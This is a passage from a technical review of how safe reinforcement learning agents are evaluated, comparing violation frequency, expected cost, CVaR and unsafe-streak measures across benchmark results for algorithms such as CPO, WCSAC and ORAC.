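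On CarButton, the one setting with no measured cost also had no return. A car can avoid every obstacle by barely moving, but it can't press buttons that way. Stricter settings didn't reliably make the car safer, since at λ = 0.2 and 0.5 it had high costs and almost no return. With three million training steps instead of one million, and a λ that rose gradually to 0.9, the cost fell to 4.0, but the return was −1.6.

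Wachi and colleagues write that almost-sure constraints usually lower the return. These results are consistent with that, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the task. HalfCheetah kept about a third of its return when it slowed down to stay within the limit, whereas CarButton lost almost all of its return at every λ of 0.05 or more. The results cover only five seeds per setting. Milosevic and colleagues rank methods by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of results, so one very unsafe training run might not affect the ranking.

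### Comparing frequency at equal return

A policy that does nothing can avoid every violation, so a low frequency of violations means little unless the return is also reported. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* therefore compares the safety of policies with similar returns.

The method aims to avoid unsafe states during training as well as afterwards. It starts from a controller that keeps the system safe but needn't perform the task especially well. The agent collects data with a slightly randomised copy of this controller, or learns from recordings of safe behaviour. It then estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s, and chooses actions with probability

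π(a | s) ∝ b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / τ),

where b(a | s) is the probability that the safe controller would take the action, and τ sets how closely the new policy follows it. An action that the controller almost never takes stays unlikely unless its estimated value is very high. This matters because the agent has never seen what happens in unsafe states and could easily overestimate the value of reaching them.

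In the CartPole test, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step until the pole tilts past 12 degrees, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. The researchers saved a copy of each policy every 100 training episodes, sorted the copies by return, and compared methods within each group. They did this in six settings, with five seeds each. The main measure was the largest angle the pole reached, averaged within each group. They also measured the unsafe-episode rate, the share of episodes in which the pole tilted past 9 degrees.

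They also measured "risk severity", defined as

(1/T) × Σ max(0, |θₜ| − 7°),

where θₜ is the angle of the pole at step t. This combines depth and duration, and it starts counting at 7 degrees rather than 9. It can therefore rank policies differently from the unsafe-episode rate. If the pole leans at 8 degrees throughout, the risk severity is 1 degree, although the episode is safe. If it spends 10 of 500 steps at 11 degrees and the rest near upright, the severity is only 0.08 degrees, but the episode is unsafe.

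Near the maximum return of 500, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* had the smallest maximum angle in all six settings and the lowest unsafe-episode rate in almost all of them. Its unsafe-episode rate was also lower than those of the other methods across most of the range of returns, and its risk severity was consistently low. The paper plots these results but gives no table of rates.

The comparison near a return of 500 is the most informative. An episode that ends early because the pole falls has by definition passed 9 degrees, so at low returns the unsafe-episode rate partly measures failure at the task. A policy that always reaches 500 steps never lets the pole past 12 degrees, so its unsafe-episode rate counts only episodes in which the pole passes 9 degrees without falling.

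The method's safety depends on the controller it starts from. In the two settings where the agent learned from recordings and could apply any force within a range, its policies looked safe but performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to an imperfect copy of the safe behaviour. They also acknowledge that a policy copied from safe recordings can still enter unsafe states.

### A touch and a crash

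P(C > 0) counts a light touch and a violent crash as the same event. Milosevic and colleagues prove that their own measure, survival probability, has a related limitation. At a fixed λ, two policies can have the same survival probability even if the expected cost of one is arbitrarily larger.

One reply is to measure frequency at more than one level. For the contact forces in *SafeVLA-Bench*, an evaluator could report the share of episodes with a force above 200 newtons and the share with a force above 500. The same idea works for episode cost. If costs are whole numbers, then

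E[C] = P(C ≥ 1) + P(C ≥ 2) + P(C ≥ 3) + …

If we plot P(C ≥ b) against b, the expected cost is the area under the curve, and the frequency of unsafe episodes is the curve's height at b = 1. For policy A, the area is a rectangle of height 1 and width 10. For policy C, it has height 0.1 and width 100, and for policy D, height 0.01 and width 1,000. All three policies therefore have an expected cost of 10, although their curves are clearly different.

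Milosevic and colleagues plot a version of this curve that they call a violation-depth profile. "Depth" here means the cost accumulated so far, not how far a signal goes past its limit. They measure the accumulated cost at the same random time as before, about 100 steps into the episode on average, so the area under the curve equals the expected discounted cost.

They plotted profiles for policies trained with SAC without constraints, and fitted each profile with an exponential curve, h × exp(−b/s). The height h estimates the probability of a violation by the random time, and the scale s describes how much cost has typically accumulated by then if a violation has occurred. When the curve fits well, h × s roughly equals the expected cost. The heights in the table are the published values divided by 100, so 1 means a violation is certain.

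| Task | Height h | Scale s | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.81 | 96.5 | 80.1 |
| Ant | 0.77 | 51.6 | 38.4 |
| Hopper | 0.63 | 72.4 | 36.7 |
| CarButton | 0.21 | 37.7 | 10.6 |
| PointPush | 0.03 | 89.9 | 4.8 |
| Humanoid | 0.003 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Ant and Hopper have nearly the same expected cost, but violations are more frequent on Ant and accumulate more cost on Hopper. The contrast is larger between Humanoid, which was unsafe in 18% of episodes, and PointPush, which was unsafe in 11%. The expected cost rounds to zero for Humanoid and is 4.8 for PointPush. Discounting explains part of this gap. If 18% of episodes have a cost of at least 1, the undiscounted mean must be at least 0.18, so most of Humanoid's violations must have come late, when discounting gave them little weight.

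A single number is enough if the profile is exponential and h = 1. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival probability then determines expected cost. In that case a violation is practically certain, and policies can differ only in the scale s. For such profiles, a discounted cost of at most 25 is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 4% at λ = 0.9. Ant and HalfCheetah come closest to this condition. The paper is inconsistent about Hopper, which is a match in its table but not in its text. On the other tasks, frequency varies too, and neither measure can replace the other.

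### Longer episodes are less often clean

The chance of a violation also depends on the length of the episode. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. Then 1% of 100-step episodes, 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes and 63% of 10,000-step episodes are unsafe. The same policy can therefore look safer on a benchmark with shorter episodes.

Expected cost also grows in proportion to the number of steps, but dividing it by that number gives a rate that is comparable across lengths. Dividing P(C > 0) by the number of steps is misleading when violations are common, because the probability can't exceed 1. If a system runs for months, almost every policy will have at least one violation, so P(C > 0) no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

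The usual remedy is to fix the episode length and report it, or to count violations per opportunity, such as each attempt to pick up an object. The equal-return comparison in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* also controls for length, because CartPole gives one unit of reward per step. The problem doesn't arise for every application. If an episode is a surgical procedure or a flight, its length is part of the task, and the patient or passenger cares about the chance that the whole episode goes without a violation.

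### How many clean episodes are enough

A more practical difficulty is that a low probability takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. If each episode is independently unsafe with probability p, the chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes, with no violation | 95% upper bound on P(C > 0) |
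|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Tetteh and Fleming test each policy for 100 episodes and Tomilin and colleagues use 128, so a policy with no violations in either test could still have one every 40 or 50 episodes on average. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. At 1,000 steps each, that is 30 million steps, three times as many as Safety Gym used to train Point and Car. If one violation occurs, the evaluator needs about 47,000 episodes.

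Comparing policies also takes many episodes. An evaluator needs about 2,300 episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that is unsafe in 1% of episodes and one that is unsafe in 2%, at the usual 5% significance level.

These bounds apply to one fixed policy. If the 100 clean episodes come from five seeds with 20 episodes each, the bound of 3% applies only to the average of the five policies. The upper bound for any one policy, with only 20 clean episodes, is 14%.

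Rare violations make expected cost just as uncertain, so this limit isn't a reason to prefer the mean. If 100 episodes have no violations, up to 3% of future episodes could still be unsafe. Each of those could cost 1,000, which would put the expected cost near 30. So 100 clean episodes don't prove that a policy meets a budget of 25 unless the evaluator can rule out very costly episodes. Otherwise, it would take 119 clean episodes. The same lack of data affects CVaR. But an evaluator can calculate the margin of error for P(C > 0) without knowing how bad the worst episodes are, because it depends only on the frequency of violations and the number of episodes.

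### Finding failures with fewer trials

Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by testing more often in situations where failure is likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated racing car and humanoid. They found that random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as training had.

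When an agent hardly ever fails, it is hard to know which situations to test. One method uses earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, which fail much more often. A network trained on those failures predicts which starting conditions are dangerous, and testers use its predictions to choose the tests for the final agent. This works if the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as the earlier versions, only less often.

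Testing mainly in dangerous situations would overstate the failure rate, so each result needs a weight. If p(x) is the probability of starting condition x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

failure rate = average over tests of (p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the agent fails, 0 otherwise).

Suppose 1% of starting conditions are dangerous, and the agent fails in half of those and never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.5%, so 1,000 random tests would produce about five failures. If the evaluator instead draws half of the tests from the dangerous conditions, there would be about 250 failures. The evaluator then weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, the true share of dangerous conditions divided by their share of the tests. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.5%, which is correct and has a much smaller margin of error than the estimate from random tests.

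Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated their rates several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The estimate is correct on average even when the predictor is poor, as long as every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of being tested. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, the test will rarely include it, and most estimates will be too low.

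*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) also concentrates on risky situations, but mainly to train the agent further. The method runs a trained policy many times and labels each run as safe or unsafe. Because the label applies to the whole run, it can cover violations that no single step reveals, such as an average speed above a limit.

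From these runs, they estimate two regions of states. In the smaller region, the chance of a violation is below a strict limit, and in the larger one it is below a looser limit, both with a chosen level of confidence. States that belong only to the larger region are "tentatively unsafe". A generative neural network, trained on the states the agent has encountered, produces more such states, and the agent trains from them. This is meant to make the policy more reliable in these states and narrow the gap between the two limits. Prashant and Easwaran report that this works significantly better than adding random disturbances or actions to training.

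Their guarantee depends on the sampled runs being representative of the runs after deployment. They mention differences between training and deployment as one reason safety limits fail in practice. The 3/n rule depends on the same assumption. Thirty thousand simulated episodes without a violation show that violations are rare in that simulator, but a robot on a wet floor may fail far more often.

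## Five algorithms re-tested on their worst episodes

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured how high the cost gets in the worst episodes, which the chance of a violation does not show. They re-tested five standard algorithms that limit only the expected cost (CPO, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC) and reported CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes alongside the mean.

Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps and then ran it for 100 episodes, with the policy always taking its mean action instead of choosing at random. They call a policy tail-safe if its ten costliest episodes have a mean cost of at most 25, the same budget that applies to the average episode. This is a strict standard, because the worst ten episodes can't have a lower mean than all hundred. A designer who accepts 25 on average might well accept 40 in a bad episode.

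All three tasks use the Point robot. In PointGoal1, the robot drives to a series of goals past hazard zones. PointGoal2 is a harder version of the same task. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the right buttons.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | Share of cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
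| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

None of these results is tail-safe, with CVaR between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. But in eight of the nine rows the mean cost is also well over budget, so an ordinary results table would already show that those policies are unsafe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 meets the budget on mean cost (19) but exceeds it in its worst episodes (139).

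The high mean costs are surprising because the Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget in Safety Gym's own results. Tetteh and Fleming trained for a tenth as many steps as Ray and colleagues used for this robot. They also tested each policy's mean actions, whereas training limits the cost of actions sampled at random from the policy. Either difference may have contributed.

The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of total cost that fell in each run's ten worst episodes (0.1 × CVaR divided by the mean cost). Where the return is above 25, these episodes account for about a quarter of the cost, so the typical episode also has a high cost. By contrast, CPO's ten worst episodes account for nearly three quarters of its cost, and its other 90 cost about 6 on average. Across the table, cost is more concentrated in the worst episodes where the return is lower,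 with one small exception. Nine rows from three tasks can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the mean is most misleading for policies that make little progress on the task.

### How much CVaR can add to the mean

Costs can't be negative, so the worst episodes can't account for more than the whole cost. This puts a ceiling on CVaR. Kim and Oh's *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) gives a standard formula that makes the derivation short. With α as the share of episodes in the tail,

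CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α.

Setting ν = 0 gives E[C]/α, and the minimum can't be larger than the value at any particular ν. Since CVaR is also at least as large as the mean,

E[C] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[C] / α.

For the worst 10% of episodes, CVaR is therefore between one and ten times the mean. It equals ten times the mean whenever at most 10% of episodes are unsafe, because the worst 10% then include every unsafe episode and so all the cost. CVaR ranks such policies in the same order as the mean does. Policies C and D from the first section both have a mean of 10 and at most 10% unsafe episodes, so both had a CVaR of 100.

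The bounds also imply that, with a budget of 25, a policy with a mean cost above 25 can't be tail-safe and one with a mean of 2.5 or less must be, so measuring CVaR can change the verdict only between those values. Of the nine rows above, only CPO's mean is in that range.

The largest ratio of CVaR to mean that Tetteh and Fleming report is 10.2, which is above the ceiling of 10. It comes from testing OQ-SAC, their own method that penalises the predicted cost of bad outcomes, on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box. They report a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Rounding explains the discrepancy, because a CVaR of 204 requires a mean of about 20.4. The true ratio must then be almost exactly 10, and the 90 episodes outside the worst 10 in each run must have cost less than 0.2 on average.

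Tetteh and Fleming take the ratio of CVaR to the mean as evidence that a moderate mean can go with a severe tail. The ratio does show that nearly all the cost fell in a tenth of the episodes or fewer, but it doesn't show how severe those episodes were. The same method also had a ratio of 10 on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, where the mean was 0.1 and CVaR was 1.0. A CVaR of 204 could come from ten episodes that cost 204 each or from three that cost 680 each, and a reader needs the share of unsafe episodes to tell which.

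CVaR is more informative when one policy's cost is spread over many episodes and another's is not. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on a task with one fixed hazard zone and a budget of 15. Their own method, WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic), limits CVaR during training. They ran 100 test episodes for each of three seeds and pooled all 300.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 10% |
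|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 90% | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost is within the budget, and CPO's is slightly over it. But in the worst 10% of episodes, SAC-Lagrangian's cost is more than twice CPO's. Comparing the two by mean cost alone would therefore favour SAC-Lagrangian, despite its far worse tail.

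The column for the worst 50% adds no information beyond the mean, since every entry is twice the mean, apart from rounding. In three of the five rows, the figure for the worst 10% is also at its maximum possible value, ten times the mean. For the strictest version of WCSAC, keeping CVaR below 15 therefore amounted to keeping the mean below 1.5.

### Ten episodes and three seeds

With 100 test episodes, an estimate of CVaR for the worst 10% averages the costs of only ten episodes. Policy D has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred, so its true CVaR is 100. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the estimate is zero. The estimate has the same chance of being 100, an 18% chance of being 200, and an 8% chance of being 300 or more.

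The estimate also tends to be too low. Policy C has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten. If a test includes seven of these high-cost episodes, the estimate is 70. If it includes thirteen, the estimate is only 100, because the tail contains just ten episodes. On average the estimate is about 88 instead of 100.

When at most ten of the hundred test episodes are unsafe, the CVaR estimate is exactly ten times the estimated mean, so both have the same percentage error. When costs are spread more smoothly, the CVaR estimate is somewhat noisier. If costs followed an exponential distribution, for example, the standard error with 100 episodes would be about 13% for CVaR and 10% for the mean.

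Differences between training runs can be much larger. On HalfCheetah, the running robot with a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian had an average CVaR of 597 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 425. More test episodes would not reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

In their main comparison, Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe on a task only if every run is tail-safe. PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR was 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant, but it fails on both tasks because at least one run on each exceeded 25. OQ-SAC fails on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, despite an average of only 10.7. Four of its five runs were safe, but the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3.

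This rule suits an engineer who trains once and deploys the result, but it is harder to pass with more seeds. A method that produces a tail-safe policy 90% of the time passes 73% of the time with three seeds and 59% with five. OQ-SAC had five seeds on Walker2d, while its competitors had three.

The table of five algorithms averages over seeds instead, which merges different policies just as the expected cost merges different episodes. CPO's mean of 19 may not describe any of its three policies. Suppose two of them had costs of 5 and 10 in every episode, and the third had a mean of 42 and a CVaR of 402. The averages would be the published 19 and 139, but the first two policies would be safe even in their worst episodes, and the third would be unsafe even on average. So the published averages don't prove that any single CPO policy was safe on average and unsafe in its worst episodes.

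For PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming also report the standard deviation of CVaR across the three seeds. For OQ-SAC, it was 139, with an average CVaR of 204. Three numbers with that average and spread must include one of about 300 or more. By the ceiling, the run with that CVaR had a mean cost of at least 30. So at least one of the three policies exceeded the budget on average too, even though the mean across seeds was within it.

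SAC-Lagrangian's results on the same task are better evidence. Across three runs, its mean cost was 8 and its CVaR was 76, with a standard deviation of 18, so no run can have had a CVaR much below 50 or a mean much below 5. The three means add up to about 24, so none can have been much above 15. All three policies therefore met the budget on average but exceeded it by a factor of about two or more in their worst episodes. Their return was also about zero, so there would have been little reason to deploy them.

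Yang and colleagues pool the episodes of all seeds before measuring the tail, which gives a different quantity from the average of each seed's tail. If one policy has a cost of 75 in every episode and two always have a cost of zero, the average of their CVaRs is 25, but the worst 10% of the pooled episodes each have a cost of 75. The pooled figure describes the risk of using a randomly chosen training run. It doesn't show whether one policy is always bad or all of them are occasionally bad.

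### Methods that limit the tail during training

WCSAC adapts SAC-Lagrangian, which trains a network called a critic to predict the future cost from each state and action. WCSAC predicts the variance of that cost as well. If future cost followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = μ + k × σ,

where k depends only on α and is about 1.75 for the worst 10%. WCSAC uses this estimate in place of the expected cost, both in the penalty on the policy and in the update of the multiplier.

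Episode costs are often not normally distributed. The formula gives the correct CVaR of 10 when applied to whole-episode costs for policy A, which has the same cost in every episode. For policy C it gives 63 instead of 100, and for policy D it gives 185, which is above the ceiling. The formula can underestimate or overestimate CVaR, so it isn't reliably cautious.

In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness with a toy game about spies. On each mission, a spy chooses how much risk to take, gains information as a reward and leaves traces as a cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total costs are roughly normally distributed. In the other, spies who have gained too little information after five missions retire early, which splits the total costs into a low group and a high group.

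The team compared the normal approximation with a critic that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly. Both kept the CVaR of the worst 10% within its limit in the first version, but only the quantile critic did in the version with two groups. Results varied more between training runs as the tail became smaller, even with the quantile critic.

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) keeps the normal approximation but replaces the multiplier. It limits how far each update can move the policy, as TRPO does, and uses the old policy's data to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR. This avoids the swings that a multiplier can cause. Kim and Oh tested it with five seeds on navigation tasks with eight hazard zones, limiting CVaR over the worst 12.5% of outcomes.

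Kim and Oh also used the normal-distribution formula to report results, instead of averaging the worst episodes. For the worst 12.5%, CVaR can't be more than eight times the mean. But for WCSAC on the Car robot, they list a mean of 0.003 violations per step and a CVaR of 0.067, about 22 times as much. Rounding can't account for the gap. Their CVaR is best read as a measure of spread and isn't comparable with Tetteh and Fleming's CVaR values.

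Kim and Oh then ran the trained policies on a real Jackal, a small wheeled robot, for ten episodes each. The TRC policy never hit an obstacle, while the CPO policy did so in four episodes. If the two were equally likely to crash, all four crashes would be CPO's about 4% of the time. WCSAC never hit anything either, but its return was negative. Ten episodes without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extended the approach to several limits at once, for example on collisions, energy use and balance.

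A limit on the tail can make an agent too cautious to find a good solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with two routes. The long route always costs 4. The short one earns more and usually costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is there. A guard is there in 10% of episodes, so the short route costs 3.8 on average, and an agent that considers only the mean should prefer it. An agent that must keep the worst 5% of episodes below a cost of 5 has to take the long route.

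SAC-Lagrangian always learned the short route. WCSAC found the long one in only three of ten training runs, and could get stuck without reaching the goal. The team's own method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), found it in eight. ORAC trains several quantile critics and, while collecting data, favours actions whose reward might be higher, and tail cost lower, than the critics' average estimates. This makes it more likely to try routes it has little data on.

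McCarthy and colleagues report both the mean and the CVaR of cost over complete test episodes. In their other test, an agent controls a building's heating and cooling, and the CVaR of episode costs fails to capture the effect of rare power cuts. These affect about 10% of time steps, but an episode lasts a month, so good and bad hours largely average out within each episode. ORAC's mean cost was 630, and its CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes was 703, only 12% higher. The team therefore also measured how often the temperature was outside its limits during power cuts, which was 65% of steps for ORAC, 70% for WCSAC and 73% for SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC did worse than ORAC on this measure despite its slightly lower CVaR.

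WCSAC sets its multiplier from its critic's estimate of risk, so the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) addresses this by using the costs of completed episodes instead. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that the paper's main benchmark tables report only the mean episode cost.

### Can training bring the tail within budget?

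Having found that the standard algorithms fail, Tetteh and Fleming tried to fix the problem with stricter methods. They collected 38 training runs, with one seed per configuration, from four families:

- Feasibility gating predicts whether the robot can stay out of danger from its current state, and pursues reward only if it can.
- Budget as state lets the policy observe how much of the budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once it has run out.
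- The tail-driven Lagrangian method sets the multiplier from the ten most recent training episodes. In one version it uses their CVaR, which for ten episodes is simply the cost of the single worst one.
- The quantile critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalises its upper end.

On PointGoal1, 17 results come from the standard 100-episode test, including one for a policy trained without constraints, and none is tail-safe. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return, 25.7, and a lower CVaR, 110. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting, and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

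Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so penalizing hazards also discourages the task. That would explain the lost return but not the large tail, because a robot that hardly attempts the task should seldom meet a hazard. The robot may occasionally drift into a hazard zone and stay there. Yang and colleagues saw agents get stuck this way early in training. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cost over time are consistent with this, since the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches. The lengths of the unsafe streaks would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

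The results were much better for running and walking robots with a speed limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC combines ORAC's approach to exploration with a fixed multiplier for each task. A version that penalised the mean predicted cost instead of the tail was also tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper, and it had a higher return on Hopper (1,246 against 877). SAC-Lagrangian produced tail-safe policies on both tasks when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a mean limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they used only one seed. Their version of WCSAC targets the tail, but its CVaR on Hopper averaged 180.

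This supports keeping expected cost as the training objective, at least on these tasks. A designer can lower the limit on the mean until the worst episodes are acceptable. A limit of 2.5 would be enough for any distribution of costs if training achieves it. A higher limit may also be enough, but the designer still has to measure the tail of the cost distribution to find out how high it can be.

Tetteh and Fleming explain the difference between the two kinds of task by looking at the episodes that stay within budget, which they call safe even if they contain some violations. Under OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within budget, with a median return above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, some had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total. On this account, the tail is controllable when a policy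 can reliably produce episodes that stay within budget and have a high return.

Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the ten worst episodes out of a hundred have a mean cost of at most 25, they can't all exceed 25, so at least 91 of the hundred must be within budget. If the policy also has a high average return, most of that return almost certainly comes from those episodes. The explanation therefore describes success more than it explains why navigation fails. Navigation may be harder because a robot on a cluttered floor has to find a way around each obstacle, while a running robot can obey a speed limit at any moment by slowing down.

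Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the data can't be used to test such an explanation, because at least one method controlled the tail on every speed-limit task and none did on any navigation task. The two types of task also differ in the pattern of their costs. To separate the effect of cost pattern from that of task type, they varied the number of hazard zones in PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number.

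| Hazard zones | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail generally gets worse as hazards are added, but even with one hazard zone the result was not tail-safe. The policy with two zones apparently failed to learn the task. It had the highest share of episodes within budget, but its CVaR was nearly three times as high as with one zone because its few bad episodes were very bad. Judged only by the share of over-budget episodes, it would have ranked safest.

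McCarthy and colleagues' results on PointGoal1 are more encouraging. With a limit on the worst 25% of episodes, ORAC had a return of 32.8, close to SAC-Lagrangian's 35.1. Its mean cost was 3.9, and its CVaR for the worst 25% was 10.0, equal to the budget. The CVaR for the worst 10% can't be more than 2.5 times the CVaR for the worst 25%, so it was at most about 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's lowest figure for the same task was 4.4 times the budget.

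The comparison isn't exact. McCarthy and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps and made each step cover more simulated time, although their budget allows the same share of unsafe steps. They also trained for five million steps instead of one million, and averaged over ten seeds. The navigation failures in Tetteh and Fleming's tests may therefore be partly due to short training, not just the task.

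## Circle2D and the length of violations during training

An episode's cost can be the same for one long violation as for many short ones. In 2024, Eckel and colleagues proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure that separates the two cases. They seem to have been the first to base a measure of safe reinforcement learning on unsafe streaks. They applied it to training rather than to finished policies.

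### How EMCC works

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues use the first, second and last third.
2. For each episode in that part, divide the length of the longest unsafe streak by the length of the episode.
3. For each batch, keep only the highest of these fractions. A batch is the set of episodes an algorithm collects before it updates the policy.
4. Keep the 10% of batches with the highest values.
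5. Average those values.

If an episode has 50 steps and its longest unsafe streak is 10 steps, its fraction is 0.2. An EMCC of 0.5 means that in the worst batches, the longest streak lasted about half an episode.

The table shows what EMCC would be for the four policies from the first section, which all have a mean cost of 10 over 1,000-step episodes.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCC, one episode per batch | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
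| EMCC, ten episodes per batch | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.96 |

EMCC distinguishes A (ten isolated unsafe steps in every episode) from B (ten in a row), but not from C, whose unsafe episodes each have 100 isolated unsafe steps. Only the longest streak counts, so additional short ones make no difference.

Policy D's score depends on the batch size. One in a hundred of its episodes is unsafe throughout. With one episode per batch, the worst 10% of batches are the worst 10% of episodes, and nine out of ten of those are clean. With ten episodes per batch, 9.6% of batches contain an unsafe episode, and each such batch gets the maximum score of 1. The score takes the maximum over the ten episodes in each batch and then the worst 10% of batches, so it reflects roughly the worst 1% of episodes. With 20 episodes per batch, it reflects roughly the worst 0.5%.

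This matters because the algorithms in the experiments used different batch sizes. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 episodes per batch on most tasks and 20 on one, while the three algorithms based on SAC collected one episode per batch. Even if all five behaved identically, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian would tend to have a higher EMCC.

### The same cost rate, different streaks

Eckel and colleagues also designed a small test environment, Circle2D, in which the agent is a point that moves around a plane for up to 50 steps. It starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the zone's centre, which is itself off limits. The best safe place is in a corridor that cuts into the zone from the left, so the agent has to go around the zone to reach it safely. The cost is 1 for each step in the zone, with a limit of 5 per episode.

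Circle2D has four levels. On level 0, the zone is solid, so an agent that runs into it stays where it was and incurs the cost. On levels 1 to 3, the agent can enter the zone. Levels 2 and 3 add more gaps in the zone's edge, where an agent can settle safely without finding the corridor.

The table shows the results for level 3. SAC-LB is a version of SAC that replaces the multiplier with a penalty based on a smoothed logarithm. WCSAC here targets the worst 50% of outcomes.

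| Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 | −4.4 |
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 | −19.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 | −14.1 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.00 | −14.0 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −15.4 |

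CPO and WCSAC both have a cost rate of 0.11, or 5.5 unsafe steps per 50-step episode. But in the last third of training, CPO's worst streaks of unsafe steps lasted about ten steps and WCSAC's about 25. The difference in batch size can't explain this, because it puts CPO at a disadvantage. After an early spike, the curves of mean cost during training make WCSAC look safer than CPO.

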